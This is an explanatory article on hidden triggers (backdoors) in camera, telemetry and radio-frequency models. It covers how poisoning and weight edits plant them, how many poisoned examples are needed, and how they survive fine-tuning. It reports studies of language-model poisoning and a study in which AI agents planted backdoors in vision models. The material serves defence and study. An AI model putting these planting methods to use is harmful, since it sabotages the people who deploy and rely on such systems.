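# Hidden triggers in deployed sensor models and how to detect them

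## What a hidden trigger is and who could plant one

A hidden trigger is an input pattern that makes a machine-learning model give a wrong answer somebody chose in advance. The rule inside the model that ties the pattern to the answer is called a backdoor, or trojan. The model works normally when the pattern is absent, so the people who test and use it may not notice anything wrong. The problem affects models that read camera images, telemetry (the streams of measurements and status values that machines, plants and networks report) or radio-frequency (RF) signals, which are sent or reflected as radio waves.

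The first published demonstration included road signs. In *BadNets*, Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017) trained a standard object-detection network of the time on 8,612 pictures from American roads to tell stop signs, speed-limit signs and warning signs apart. They then trained further copies after pasting a small image at the foot of the sign in some of the pictures, about the size a Post-it note would be on a real sign. The image was a yellow square for one copy, a bomb for another and a flower for a third. They labelled each doctored stop sign "speed limit".

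| Model | Ordinary signs read correctly | Ordinary speed-limit signs read correctly | Stop signs with the trigger read as speed limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honestly trained | 90.0% | 88.3% | – |
| Yellow square | 89.3% | 82.9% | 90.3% |
| Bomb | 87.1% | 76.3% | 94.2% |
| Flower | 90.2% | 84.7% | 93.7% |

A customer who looked only at the overall score would probably have accepted all three. But the third column shows that the bomb version lost twelve points on ordinary speed-limit signs, so a customer who compared it with an honestly trained model on each kind of sign could have noticed a problem.

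Nearly all of this work used stored image files. In an outdoor test, the researchers stuck a yellow Post-it note on a stop sign near their office and photographed it, and the model read the sign as a speed limit with 95% confidence. They reported only one picture of one sign, and the network is now old and had only three kinds of sign to choose from. The experiment proved that a working sign detector can contain a backdoor, but it is poor evidence for how often a sticker would fool a current detector in a moving car.

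### Planting and activation

A backdoor attack has two phases. In the planting phase, the attacker puts the rule into the model, either by poisoning (adding or altering training data so that the model learns something the attacker wants) or by changing the model itself. In the activation phase, someone presents the trigger to the deployed model. Months can pass between the two phases, and different people can carry them out.

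Gu and colleagues wrote the attacker's aim as two conditions on the backdoored model, F′. First, F′ must reach an accuracy of at least a\*, the customer's threshold for accepting the model, on labelled data that the customer has kept back and the attacker has never seen. Second, for every input x that carries the trigger, written P(x) = 1, F′ must return a label l(x) that the attacker has chosen and that differs from the output of F\*, the model that honest training would have produced.

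The trigger also has to be rare in normal operation. According to IARPA's *TrojAI*, the web page of a US intelligence research programme on backdoors, a common trigger would spoil the model's ordinary performance and make its users suspicious. The trigger can still be an ordinary object rather than an odd sticker. The same page describes a model that sorts people into soldiers and civilians by their clothing, with a backdoor that makes it treat anyone wearing a military patch as a civilian. The attacker only has to make sure the patch is in view at the right moment.

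Three numbers describe how well a backdoor works. Suppose a factory trains a camera model on 10,000 pictures of machine parts, 100 of which an attacker has doctored. The poisoning rate, the share of the training data that the attacker has doctored, is 1%. The model correctly judges 940 of 1,000 untouched test pictures, so its clean accuracy is 94%. When the trigger is added to 200 pictures of cracked parts, the model passes 180 of them as sound, as the attacker wanted, so the attack success rate is 90%. If a model without the backdoor had scored 945 out of 1,000 on the untouched pictures, the gap of five would be smaller than the expected variation between two test sets of that size.

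A trigger can cause errors just by covering part of the object, so a high published success rate means little unless the same inputs have also been tested on a clean model. Gu and colleagues ran this test for a version of their attack that aimed at any wrong label. The yellow square lowered the clean network's accuracy from 90.0% to 82.0% and the backdoored network's from 86.4% to 1.3%. Published poisoning rates also depend on how they are counted. In the same paper, the researchers added doctored copies to the original data instead of replacing pictures, and they calculated the rate as a share of the original set. Adding 1,000 copies to 10,000 pictures therefore counts as 10%, although the copies make up only 9.1% of the enlarged set.

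### How a backdoor differs from other attacks

To someone standing at the roadside, the BadNets attack would look the same as an evasion attack, in which a specially computed input fools a model nobody has tampered with. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy from the US standards institute NIST, describes an experiment in which researchers misled such a model by putting black and white stickers on road signs. An evasion attacker changes only the input, and only while the system is in use. The attacker therefore has to work out which pattern will fool the model from its internals, its outputs for repeated queries, or a substitute model that behaves similarly. With a backdoor, the attacker chooses the pattern first and has the model learn it, so a plain yellow note is enough.

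Spoofing means feeding false readings to a sensor or data link, regardless of the model that processes them. It also happens during use, but the model may be working perfectly. If someone replays yesterday's pressure readings into a pipeline's control room, the engineers there are misled as much as the software is. One way to tell these attacks apart is to ask what would happen if the owner swapped in an honestly trained model. The swap would remove the error caused by a backdoor, apart from any confusion the sticker itself creates, but it would do nothing against spoofing. It may or may not help against an evasion attack because, as Vassilev and colleagues explain, inputs computed to fool one model often fool another.

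In ordinary poisoning, the attacker alters the training data and then needs to do nothing more. Some of these attacks aim to degrade the whole model, which the usual accuracy measurements tend to reveal. Others change the model's answer on a few inputs the attacker chose beforehand. A backdoor also often begins with poisoned data, but it works on any input that carries the trigger, including scenes the attacker has never seen. Vassilev and colleagues note that backdoor attacks are the only ones in the literature that require control over both the training data and the input at the time of use. This makes them harder to carry out and gives the defender two chances to catch them.

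A trigger can also arise without an attacker. A natural trigger is a pattern that misleads a model because of an accidental shortcut in its training data. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence*, the final report of the TrojAI programme (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), gives the example of a model that has learned to associate cows with grassy backgrounds. Someone who discovers such a shortcut can exploit it much like a planted trigger, and it is then hard to tell from the model alone whether anyone planted it.

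### What the wrong answer can be

The stop sign error was a misclassification, in which the model detects an object but identifies it incorrectly. A more everyday example would be a camera above a recycling belt that mistakes glass jars for plastic whenever they carry a certain label.

Suppression means that the trigger stops a model from producing an output it should produce. For example, a model that watches the telemetry of a supermarket's freezers might raise no alarm about a rising temperature if a certain short sequence of door readings came just before. Reese and colleagues describe suppression in network security, where an attacker poisons the training data of an intrusion detector and later marks hostile traffic with the trigger so that the detector lets it through. Suppression is hard to investigate because the alarm log has no entry for the missed event.

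A false positive occurs when a sensor reports an object that isn't there or raises an alarm without cause. For example, a radar sensor that guards a warehouse at night might report a person in an empty hall whenever a nearby transmitter sends a certain pattern of pulses. After a few false alarms in one week, the guards may stop coming, which could be the attacker's aim. The jar, freezer and warehouse examples are hypothetical.

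### The ways in

Who could plant a backdoor depends on how the model was made. Most routes run through the supply chain, meaning the data, services and files that the owner of the finished system did not produce. In the table, "weights" are the numbers that a network learns in training and that make up the finished model.

| Route | What the attacker must be able to do | What the attacker must know |
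|---|---|---|
| Public or collected data | Insert or alter some examples, and usually their labels | That the developer uses this data, and for roughly what task |
| Outsourced training | Run the training or interfere with it | The model's design and data, which the customer hands over |
| Downloaded weights | Publish a model, or replace the file on its server or on the way | What sort of task people download it for |
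| Retraining on data from the field | Influence what the sensors record before the next update | That the owner retrains the model, and how new data gets its labels |
| Insider | Misuse existing access to data, code or weights | Little beyond what the job already provides, often including the acceptance tests |

Large public image collections are often only lists of web addresses, with the pictures stored on many servers under many owners. Reese and colleagues recount a 2023 conference talk by the security researcher Will Pearce, who pointed out that some of these domains expire and go up for sale. A buyer can then serve altered pictures to everyone who still downloads from the old address. The attacker needs no access to the developer's computers and never sees the model. Poisoning is easier when the attacker controls the labels, but Vassilev and colleagues also describe "clean-label" attacks,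 in which the poisoned examples keep their correct labels and the attacker typically needs more of them. A firm that records all its own data avoids the risk from expired domains, but an attacker could still place objects in front of its cameras during recording.

Outsourced training gives the attacker the most freedom. In the scenario that Gu and colleagues describe, the trainer can alter the training data, the settings or the finished weights, and can see everything except the customer's held-out test data. Even if the trainer is honest, an intruder with access to a customer's private models can do much of what a dishonest trainer can. Reese and colleagues report that the security firm Wiz found configuration errors on AI platforms run by SAP and Hugging Face that gave outsiders such access.

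A backdoor in downloaded weights can survive retraining for a new purpose, though in a weakened form. Gu and colleagues took a backdoored model for American traffic signs and retrained its last layers on clean pictures of Swedish signs. The backdoor was designed to cause any wrong label, not a particular one. The retrained model read 74.9% of ordinary Swedish signs correctly, but only 61.6% of those with the trigger. A model without the backdoor, retrained in the same way, scored 72.7% and 70.2%. When the researchers strengthened the backdoor before handing the model over, accuracy fell to 45.1% on signs with the trigger and 68.3% on ordinary ones.

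They also looked at how people obtained such files. The most popular collection at the time, the Caffe Model Zoo, had 22 entries without a checksum, a short fingerprint that lets users verify that a file is the one its author uploaded. For one well-liked model, the checksum did not match the file, and none of the 24 comments below it mentioned this. The researchers suspected a forgotten update. Even a matching checksum would prove only that nobody changed the file after its publication, which does not help if the publisher planted the backdoor. Malware scanners do not solve this problem either. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) distinguishes malicious code hidden in a model file, which scanners look for, from a backdoor in the weights, which contains no malicious code.

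Models already in products are vulnerable too. PromptRiskDB's *Backdoor Attack on Deep Learning Models in Mobile Apps* records a study in which Microsoft researchers identified 54 Android apps from Google Play that were vulnerable to backdoor insertion. The study was a research demonstration, not a criminal attack.

Planting a hidden trigger now takes less skill than it used to. *AI Agents Plant Hidden Backdoors in Vision Models by Editing Weights Directly* (Faisal, 2026) reports on work at Purdue and Stony Brook universities in which two of Anthropic's AI models, given only a description of the wanted behaviour, planted backdoors in five openly available models that read images and text. The edits required no training, changed as little as 0.0003% of the weights, and cost less than $30 per backdoor, with success rates of up to 100%. *Microsoft researchers demonstrate hidden backdoor technique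 for AI agents* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes another method that needs small changes and no retraining. The targets were content filters, text readers and software agents, so it is unclear how well this carries over to a radar or vibration model. But defenders can no longer assume that an attacker who can edit the weights file also needs the training data or much expertise.

Retraining on field data matters most for telemetry. Machines wear and seasons change, so owners often update a plant's attack detector with recent operating data. Vassilev and colleagues describe how an attacker can imitate the signals of corrupted sensors while this data is being recorded, so that the detector learns to accept them and misses a later real attack. They class this as ordinary poisoning. It becomes a backdoor in the strict sense if the detector fails to raise an alarm only when a particular pattern is present.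 A detector that learns what is normal from unlabelled recordings is easier to mislead in one respect, because the attacker doesn't need to falsify any labels.

An insider can use any of these routes without having to break in. Most of the cases that Reese and colleagues list are thefts of code or trade secrets. In the case closest to sabotage, an intern at ByteDance reportedly interfered with model training. Reuters carried the report from a Chinese outlet, and little is publicly known about the incident.

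### What the evidence consists of

Most of what researchers know about triggers in sensor models comes from simulation, where they use software to add the trigger to stored data, as in the table of road signs above. This allows thousands of trials but leaves out distance, weather, sensor noise and everything else that comes between an object and its recording. Laboratory and outdoor tests include these factors, usually with far fewer trials. Other evidence comes from government contests, chiefly TrojAI, in which research teams had to identify which of many models carried a backdoor. Because the organisers planted the triggers themselves, they can count errors exactly, but a real attacker may choose different triggers. Kristopher Reese, the programme's manager, said in IARPA's *The IC is Reigning-in Trojan AI Intruders* (2024) that the teams could plant backdoors "with relative ease" and that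 detection was harder, especially in larger models.

Vassilev and colleagues list three real cases of poisoning: Microsoft's chatbot Tay, which users corrupted within a day in 2016; mass mailings meant to retrain Gmail's spam filter; and doctored samples sent to the malware-scanning service VirusTotal. All three systems kept learning from data that strangers sent them. None of the three accounts involves sensor data or a hidden trigger.

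Web and news searches in December 2026 found no publicly confirmed case of a backdoor in a fielded sensor model. Reese and colleagues likewise wrote in January 2026 that hidden triggers are "not currently being seen in the wild" and that the programme's detectors, when run on models from public repositories, had found no coordinated attack on widely deployed systems. They warn against taking comfort from this. Attackers do have a motive, and *The Data Is the Target* (Probasco, 2026) treats corrupting data as a possible military strategy now that armed forces rely on AI to help them choose targets. A successful attack would also be easy to miss. A model with 94% clean accuracy already makes six mistakes in every hundred readings, so an owner who sees one more has no particular reason to suspect a trigger.

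## How a model learns to obey a trigger

Training adjusts a model's weights in many small steps, each in the direction that lowers the average loss on the training examples. The loss function measures the error in each answer, and is near zero for a confident correct answer and large for a confident mistake. Training treats every label as correct, so a doctored example counts as much as a genuine one.

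Li, Koren and colleagues (2021), in *Anti-Backdoor Learning*, describe training on poisoned data as learning two tasks at once. If r is the poisoning rate, the quantity that training minimises is

L = (1 − r) × (average loss on clean examples, with their true labels) + r × (average loss on triggered examples, with the attacker's label).

Clean examples do not contain the trigger, so the model can respond to the trigger in any way without increasing its loss on them. The easiest way to reduce the loss on poisoned examples is to give the attacker's answer whenever the trigger appears. Ordinary training therefore tends to produce a model with good clean accuracy and a working backdoor, which is what the attacker wants.

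### Why models pick up triggers so quickly

A van can be any color, near or far, partly hidden or blurred by rain, so a network needs many layers to find what pictures of vans have in common. A trigger sticker looks almost the same in every poisoned picture and always comes with the same label. According to *Mitigating Backdoors via Decoy Shortcuts and Knowledge Decoupling* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a few neurons are enough to connect the sticker to the label.

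In one experiment, researchers added a shallow, two-layer side branch to an image network. They trained the two together on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small pictures in ten classes, poisoned with each of five attacks in turn. Early in training, the side branch obeyed the trigger more often than the main network did, but it was worse at classifying ordinary pictures.

Li, Koren and colleagues poisoned 10% of CIFAR-10 with each of nine attacks, and every time the loss on triggered examples fell faster than the loss on clean ones. For six of the attacks, the loss on triggered examples was almost zero after two passes through the data. *BackdoorBench* (2024), a large comparison of attacks and defences, found the same in most cases, but with BadNets triggers the training loss on poisoned examples was sometimes no lower than on clean ones. A defender who removes whatever the model learns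 unusually early would therefore miss some poisoned examples, and would also discard some clean ones that are easy to learn.

Networks often rely on a feature that is easy to extract from the input, even when a harder one predicts the label more reliably. Researchers call this shortcut learning. *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* (2023) explains it by how reliably a feature predicts the label and how easily the network can extract it. A planted trigger is easy to extract, and it predicts the label perfectly among the examples that contain it.

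Experiments without any attacker show how strong the preference can be. *Do We Always Need the Simplicity Bias?* (2025) trained a standard network on collages that paired a handwritten digit with a photograph, where either half was enough to identify the label. The network relied on the digits, and its accuracy on the photographs was no better than chance, 10%. In *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective* (2026), the colour of a digit predicted its class, and the network learned the colour at the start of training and the shape only later. The same preference produces natural triggers, but it isn't fixed. A different activation function (the simple operation that each neuron applies to its input) shifted it in the first experiment, and smaller batches of training data weakened it in the second.

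### A toy alarm

Consider a made-up model that watches a pump and computes a score

s = e − 8t,

where e is the evidence of a fault and t is 1 if the trigger is present and 0 otherwise. The model converts the score into an alarm probability, p = 1/(1 + exp(−s)). With e = 3 and no trigger, p is about 0.95. With the trigger, the score drops to −5 and p to about 0.007. The evidence would have to exceed 8 before an alarm became more likely than not.

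In clean data t is always 0, so the second term is also 0. Models with a weight of 8, 0 or 800 would give identical answers on every clean example, so no amount of clean testing can distinguish them. The 8 is easy to spot in the formula, but a real network has millions of weights, and nothing marks which ones respond to the trigger.

The toy model also shows how training sets the coefficient of t. In the standard training method, each example changes this coefficient by (step size) × (label − p) × t, where the label is 1 for "alarm" and 0 for "no alarm". Suppose the coefficient starts at 0, the step size is 0.1, and the attacker supplies triggered recordings of faulty pumps, all with e = 3 and the label "no alarm". The first recording changes the coefficient by −0.095. After about 40 recordings, the alarm probability for a triggered fault has fallen to one half, and after about 260 it is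 5%. Clean examples have t = 0, so they don't change the coefficient, however many there are. In real networks, the same weights serve many features, so clean examples do disturb the backdoor a little.

Suppose a trigger pattern occurs naturally in one of every 100,000 images. The chance that a test set of 10,000 images contains it at least once is 1 − (1 − 1/100,000)^10,000, or about 10%. A tester would need about 300,000 images for a 95% chance. Even if the pattern does appear once in the 10,000-image set, the resulting error lowers the measured accuracy by only 0.01 percentage points.

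A tester who does find the pattern may still see nothing wrong. The organisers of TrojAI planted triggers that worked only on one class of object, in one part of the picture or in one colour. Reese and colleagues explain that the training data also included the trigger on other classes, with correct labels, so that the model learned to ignore it there. In the toy alarm, t would then be 1 only when the pattern appears in the right circumstances.

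### Poisoning with true labels

BadNets used label-changing poisoning. Its altered road signs carried false labels, so a person checking the data could have noticed a stop sign labelled "speed limit". In clean-label poisoning, the attacker adds the trigger only to examples that already belong to the desired class, so the labels stay correct. For the pump, these would be recordings of healthy machines labelled "no alarm". The model learns to treat the trigger as another sign of health, and later does so even when the pump is broken.

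Each such example changes the model less. A healthy pump with e = −3 already has an alarm probability of only 0.047, so the first triggered recording changes the coefficient by about −0.005, a twentieth as much as in the label-changing case. This helps explain why clean-label attacks usually need more examples.

Poisoning can work even when it alters only a small part of the training data. In *Dataset Poisoning Attacks on Behavioral Cloning Policies*, Kalra, Datta and colleagues (2025) trained a model to drive in a simulated car race by imitating recordings of a skilled driver. They placed a red square of 3 × 3 pixels in the corner of 5% of the frames in which the driver accelerated, or 2.31% of all frames. The model then accelerated in 96% of frames with the square, compared with 31% without poisoning. Its normal driving score was 839, against 841 for the unpoisoned model. The score stayed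 roughly stable until the square was in 70–80% of the acceleration frames.

Object detectors have a different weak point because their training data contains large unlabelled areas. Cheng, Hu and Cheng (2023), in *Attacking by Aligning*, scattered a small noise pattern over the backgrounds of training pictures. The detector learned to treat the pattern as background and then overlooked objects that carried it. When the researchers placed the pattern on labelled hair dryers instead, the detector reported hair dryers wherever the pattern appeared.

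The method also works on data that people can't judge by eye. For a TrojAI round on network security, the organisers trained models to tell the traffic of hijacked computers from ordinary traffic. Reese and colleagues report that the organisers added triggers only to ordinary traffic and didn't change its labels. The organisers changed the contents of data packets but not the headers, so that the traffic remained valid.

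### Backdoors without poisoned data

Someone who can edit the toy alarm does not need to train it, because they can write the −8 into the formula. Choudhary, Patlan and colleagues (2026) did the equivalent to already trained image classifiers in *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters*. They changed a small part of the weights in the final layers so that a signal from the trigger passed through to the chosen class, and added random noise that masked the change. On CIFAR-10, the trigger succeeded on 93.5% to 99.6% of pictures, depending on the type of network.

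Clean accuracy fell by 1.5 to 8.5 percentage points. Anyone who knew the original model's score would notice the larger loss, but a customer who has only the altered file might take it for an ordinary, slightly mediocre model.

An attacker can also put the rule into the architecture, the arrangement of layers and connections. In the toy, this would be an extra branch that detects the pattern and subtracts 8 from the score. Retraining changes the weights but not the architecture, so it might not remove the branch. Reese and colleagues left these backdoors out of TrojAI because inspection reveals them more easily. Most models follow well-known published designs, and a buyer can ask the supplier to justify any departure from them.

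### What makes a trigger easy to learn

An attacker might be expected to use the strongest possible trigger in the training data. Flynn, Goldhirsh and colleagues (2026), in *When Stronger Triggers Backfire*, proved that this can weaken the attack. For a simple classifier trained with a squared-error loss, they found that the influence the trigger gains over the finished model is approximately

h(α) = Aα / (B + Cα²),

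where α is the trigger's strength in the training data, and A, B and C are positive numbers that depend on the data and the poisoning rate. The influence rises at first, peaks at α = √(B/C), and then declines.

The toy alarm shows why. Suppose the attacker exaggerates the trigger in training so that it counts as t = 10. A coefficient of −0.8 then takes 8 points off the score, which leaves the triggered examples with almost no loss, so they stop changing the weights. In use, a trigger of normal strength has t = 1 and takes off only 0.8, so the pump's alarm probability is still 0.90. Flynn and colleagues observed the same rise and fall in ResNet-18, a deep network they trained 25 times on two classes of CIFAR-10 with 5% of the data poisoned.

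Size has a similarly mixed effect. When Cheng and colleagues used the trigger to create false objects, the attack succeeded 86.0% of the time with a 10 × 10 pixel pattern, 97.7% at 20 × 20 and 99.1% at 30 × 30. Larger triggers also generally worked better on the detectors in *Backdoor Attacks on Open Vocabulary Object Detectors via Multi-Modal Prompt Tuning* (2025), although the best attack there still succeeded 75% of the time at the smallest size. But *Hidden Backdoor Attack on Deep Contrastive Clustering* (2026), which studies models that group pictures without labels, reports that a 50 × 50 pixel patch did more damage than a 40 × 40 or 60 × 60 one. The paper's explanation is that an oversized patch interferes with the picture's own content and is no longer a compact shortcut.

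Contrast and consistency also affect how well a model learns a trigger. In the driving experiment, a patch of grey noise controlled the model in 80% of frames, compared with 96% for the red square. Kalra and colleagues used the same noise in every poisoned frame because noise that changed each time would have given the model little to learn.

To work, a trigger also has to resemble the one in the training data. Li, Zhai and colleagues (2021), in *Backdoor Attack in the Physical World*, trained networks on CIFAR-10 with a small black and grey square in one corner. When they moved the square by two or three pixels in the test pictures, which are 32 pixels wide, the attack's success rate fell from 100% to below 50%. Making the grey parts darker also reduced success sharply, but making them lighter had little effect. An attacker can reduce this sensitivity by varying the trigger during training.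 Still, a success rate measured with a fixed, digitally inserted trigger is a poor guide to how well the attack would work on a street camera.

Rarity helps the attacker because it keeps the trigger out of clean tests and leaves few clean examples that contradict the rule. If t were often 1 in recordings of real pump faults, those examples would push the coefficient back towards zero. Flynn and colleagues proved a version of this: for their simple classifier, a trigger of a given strength works best in the direction in which clean data vary least. That might be a corner of the image that is nearly always black, or a frequency band in which a machine is normally silent. *Demystifying Poisoning Backdoor Attacks from a Statistical Perspective* (2023) uses a different argument to reach a similar conclusion, that an arbitrarily small trigger can be enough if it lies in a direction in which clean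 data never vary.

### How much poisoned data it takes

Published poisoning rates range from a fraction of a per cent to the whole data set. The table includes the experiments above and *Sparse Poison, Strong Hijack* (2026), which poisoned a model that controls a simulated robot arm.

| Model and effect of the trigger | Poisoning rate | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Picture classifier, wrong class (Li, Koren and colleagues) | 0.5% | Nearly 100% for four of six attacks |
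| Object detector, false hair dryers (Cheng and colleagues) | 0.16% | 99.1% |
| Object detector, missing objects (Cheng and colleagues) | 1% | 43.9% |
| The same | 5% | 92.6% |
| The same | 10% | 93.5% |
| Simulated driving, acceleration (Kalra and colleagues) | 2.31% | 96% |
| Simulated robot arm, wrong movement (*Sparse Poison, Strong Hijack*) | 1% | 86.4% |

An attack's success rate often levels off once the model has learned the rule. In *CIS-BA* (2025), the trigger for an object detector was a person holding an umbrella overhead, and poisoning more than 0.9% of the data raised the success rate little further.

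Most of these experiments used a data set of fixed size, so the number and the share of poisoned examples rose together, and the results can't show which of the two matters. The clearest evidence comes from language models. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, trained models of four sizes from scratch. About 250 poisoned documents were enough to plant the trigger in all of them, although the largest model saw more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. Those documents made up 0.00016% of the largest model's training text. One hundred were too few at any size.

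*SilentCall* (Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues, 2026) varied the two quantities separately in 161 runs that further trained an existing language model. Again, the number of poisoned examples determined whether a backdoor formed. Below a certain number it never did, even when poisoned examples made up almost half of the data. The clean examples kept the backdoor tied to its trigger. When poisoned examples outnumbered clean ones, the model often misbehaved without the trigger too, which would make the attack much easier to notice.

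It is uncertain how far this carries over to sensor models. The toy alarm offers one reason to expect that it does, since clean examples do not change the trigger's coefficient. But developers often train sensor models on the same small data set many times, with a penalty on large weights that pulls the coefficient back towards zero at every step. The formula of Flynn and colleagues applies to a classifier trained to completion with such a penalty. Under this formula, a weak trigger's influence is roughly proportional to the poisoned share of the data, while a strong trigger's influence is almost independent of that share.

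No number of poisoned examples is safe in every case either. Cheng and colleagues had about 118,000 training pictures, so the 0.16% in the table is roughly 190 pictures and the 1% is roughly 1,200. Poisoning 190 pictures produced false hair dryers almost every time, probably because every hair dryer in the training data carried the pattern, while poisoning 1,200 made objects disappear less than half the time. Li, Koren and colleagues note that some attacks on picture classifiers succeed with only 50 or 100 examples, so even a very large data set may not dilute the poison to a harmless level.

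### What later training does to a backdoor

Many owners fine-tune a model before use, which means they continue its training on a smaller set of their own data. Fine-tuning on clean data does not reliably remove a backdoor. It would not change the backdoor in the toy alarm, because t is always 0 in clean data. In real networks, the backdoor shares weights with useful features, and the results vary widely.

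Cheng and colleagues fine-tuned their poisoned detector on 21,000 clean pictures. Afterward, the trigger that made it report false objects still worked nearly 100% of the time, and the trigger that made it miss objects worked more than 90% of the time. For the robot arm in *Sparse Poison, Strong Hijack*, attack success fell from 86.4% to 77.4% after 1,000 steps of clean training and to 73.4% after 5,000. The robot's success at its normal tasks also fell, from 95.2% to 90.2%, so attack success probably fell partly because the robot had become less capable overall.

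When Choudhary and colleagues fine-tuned the classifiers whose weights they had edited, attack success dropped inconsistently across combinations of network and data set, and they call fine-tuning unreliable as a defence on its own. Souly and colleagues found that further clean training slowly weakened a backdoor in a language model, at a rate that depended on how the poisoned examples had been mixed into the earlier data. An owner can't tell in advance which outcome to expect.

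Fine-tuning can activate a backdoor. In *Poison-then-Hide*, Jin, Gourabathina and colleagues (2026) planted a backdoor in general-purpose image models, then trained them further so that the trigger had little effect on the published version. The backdoor became active again when a user fine-tuned the whole model on clean data. Across their main tests, fine-tuning raised the attack success rate by an average of 57 percentage points.

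In one test with satellite pictures, the attackers prepared a ResNet-50 model with one collection and the user fine-tuned it on another. Both collections contained a class of parking lots. After fine-tuning, the trigger made the model report a parking lot in 87% of pictures that showed something else, compared with 18% for the best earlier method of this kind. The attackers had to guess the user's task well enough to collect similar pictures, and Jin and colleagues do not claim that the attack works on unrelated tasks. But a buyer who tests a downloaded model only on arrival could miss such a backdoor, so the model also needs testing after the last round of training.

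A backdoor can remain in a model even when the attack success rate is low after an attempted repair. *Uncovering, Explaining, and Mitigating the Superficial Safety of Backdoor Defense* (2024) reports reactivating backdoors in models that standard methods had apparently cleaned. *Rethinking Backdoor Adversarial Unlearning through the Lens of Catastrophic Forgetting* (2026) still treats these remaining traces as an unsolved weakness of most repair methods.

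## Wrong labels, missing objects and false objects in camera images

Cameras on streets, vehicles and production lines often feed object detectors. An image classifier gives one answer for a whole picture, but an object detector draws a box around each object it recognises and gives the box a class label and a confidence score between 0 and 1. A trigger can therefore change one object's label without changing the others. It can also remove an object from the results or add one that doesn't exist.

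### How a detector works and where a trigger can act

Imagine a detector above a cycle path that knows only two classes, people and bicycles. One person is standing on the path.

The detector starts with candidate boxes, which are parts of the picture that might contain an object. A two-stage detector such as Faster R-CNN first finds regions that probably contain an object of any class, then classifies each one. A one-stage detector such as YOLO predicts boxes and classes together across the whole picture. Both produce far more candidates than there are objects, so the person on the path may get dozens of overlapping boxes.

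A trigger can already act when a detector decides whether a region contains an object. Cheng and colleagues planted backdoors by placing a noise pattern in the backgrounds of training pictures, and they mapped the scores that YOLOv3 and Faster R-CNN use for this decision. When the pattern lay on an object, the score there dropped sharply. If the first stage of Faster R-CNN rates a region as empty, the second stage never classifies it, even if the object is clearly visible.

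Next, the detector scores each remaining candidate for every class. Many detectors include a "background" class for boxes that contain nothing of interest. Suppose one box around the person has raw scores of 5 for "person", 1 for "bicycle" and 2 for "background". Softmax, the usual way to convert scores to confidences, raises e to the power of each score and divides each result by their total. This gives "person" a confidence of 0.94. If a trigger adds 6 to the bicycle score, "bicycle" rises to 0.88 and "person" drops to 0.12.

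The detector then discards every candidate whose confidence is below a threshold, often 0.5. A trigger can therefore hide an object by pushing the confidence below that threshold, even if some evidence of the object remains.

Several boxes around the same person usually pass the threshold, and non-maximum suppression (NMS) removes the duplicates. NMS keeps the box with the highest confidence and discards others that overlap it too much. It measures overlap by intersection over union (IoU), the area that two boxes share divided by the area they cover together. Two boxes of 100 × 200 pixels, one shifted 20 pixels to the right, share 16,000 pixels and cover 24,000, so their IoU is 0.67. Detectors usually run NMS separately for each class, so a "bicycle" box doesn't remove a "person" box in the same place, and a triggered object can end up with two labels. A trigger can also slow NMS down by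 making the detector produce far more boxes.

Some newer detectors have no NMS step. *DETOUR* (Liu, Qiao and colleagues, 2026) attacked one of these, DETR, which uses the transformer architecture also found in language models. DETR makes a fixed number of predictions for each picture. Training matches each real object to exactly one prediction and teaches the model to label the rest "no object". A trigger can hide an object from DETR by making "no object" the highest-scoring label for the prediction that would otherwise detect it.

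### The four effects in BadDet

*BadDet* (Chan, Dong and colleagues, 2022) defined four effects that a trigger can have on a detector. Later work has largely kept this scheme, including *ODPure* (2026), a method for cleaning triggered pictures as they arrive. In *BadDet*'s threat model, the attacker could alter training pictures and labels but had no access to the training itself. The trigger was a small chessboard pattern, and every attack used the class "person". The table gives *BadDet*'s results on COCO, a standard collection of everyday photographs with labelled objects of 80 classes.

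| Effect of the trigger | False labels in the training data | Poisoning rate | Success, Faster R-CNN | Success, YOLOv3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A false person appears around it | An extra "person" box | 10% | 95.4% | 95.8% |
| The object it lies on becomes a person | "Person" for that object | 30% | 62.8% | 59.4% |
| Every object in the picture becomes a person | "Person" for all objects | 30% | 47.4% | 48.5% |
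| The person it lies on vanishes | No box for that person | 20% | 80.0% | 57.4% |

False objects were the easiest to produce, although this attack used the least poisoned data. The detector reported the false people with an average confidence above 0.95. It only had to learn what the trigger looks like, whereas for the other effects the trigger has to outweigh the visible features of a real object. Relabelling the whole scene is harder still because one pattern in a corner has to affect objects far from it.

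The detector's average confidence in the people who vanished was more than 0.75 without the trigger and below 0.22 with it. Over 80% of their bounding boxes scored below 0.15 with the trigger. Lowering the confidence threshold from 0.5 to 0.3 would therefore have recovered few of them and caused more false detections in ordinary scenes.

Chan and colleagues also put the pattern on objects in front of detectors trained on clean data. Fewer than 5% of the objects vanished, so the pattern did not work just by covering them. When they tried to hide sheep instead of people, success on Faster R-CNN fell to 37.2%, from 67.3% for people on a similar data set. The training data contained few sheep, so they could poison only 1% of the pictures. False sheep still appeared 98.7% of the time.

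### Why a missing object is a wrong label

Inside most detectors, a missing object is nearly the same kind of failure as a wrong label. In *BadDet+*, Dunnett, Arablouei and colleagues (2026) describe a disappearance as a misclassification in which the attacker's chosen class is "background". In the cycle path example, suppose the trigger adds 5 to the background score and leaves the bicycle score unchanged. "Background" then gets 0.88 and "person" 0.12, almost the same split as when the trigger turned the person into a bicycle. But a detector doesn't draw boxes around background, so the person doesn't appear in the results.

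Some detectors have no background class. They give each class an independent confidence and treat a region as background if all the confidences are low. To hide a person from such a detector, the trigger has to lower the "person" confidence without raising any other.

Dunnett and colleagues found it harder to train a detector to miss objects than to mislabel them. Their explanation is that nearly all candidates in ordinary training are background, so a few poisoned objects labeled as background have little influence on the weights. Poisoned objects labeled with a false class such as "bus" have more influence because far fewer training examples belong to that class.

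The training curves of Cheng and colleagues complicate this account, because on YOLOv3 their disappearance attack already worked well after one pass through the data, while their false-object attack took longer. They suggest this is because a noise pattern looks more like simple background textures, such as brick or calm water, than like a hair dryer. The false-object attack still ended up more successful on all four detectors they tested.

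### Poisoned pictures with correct boxes

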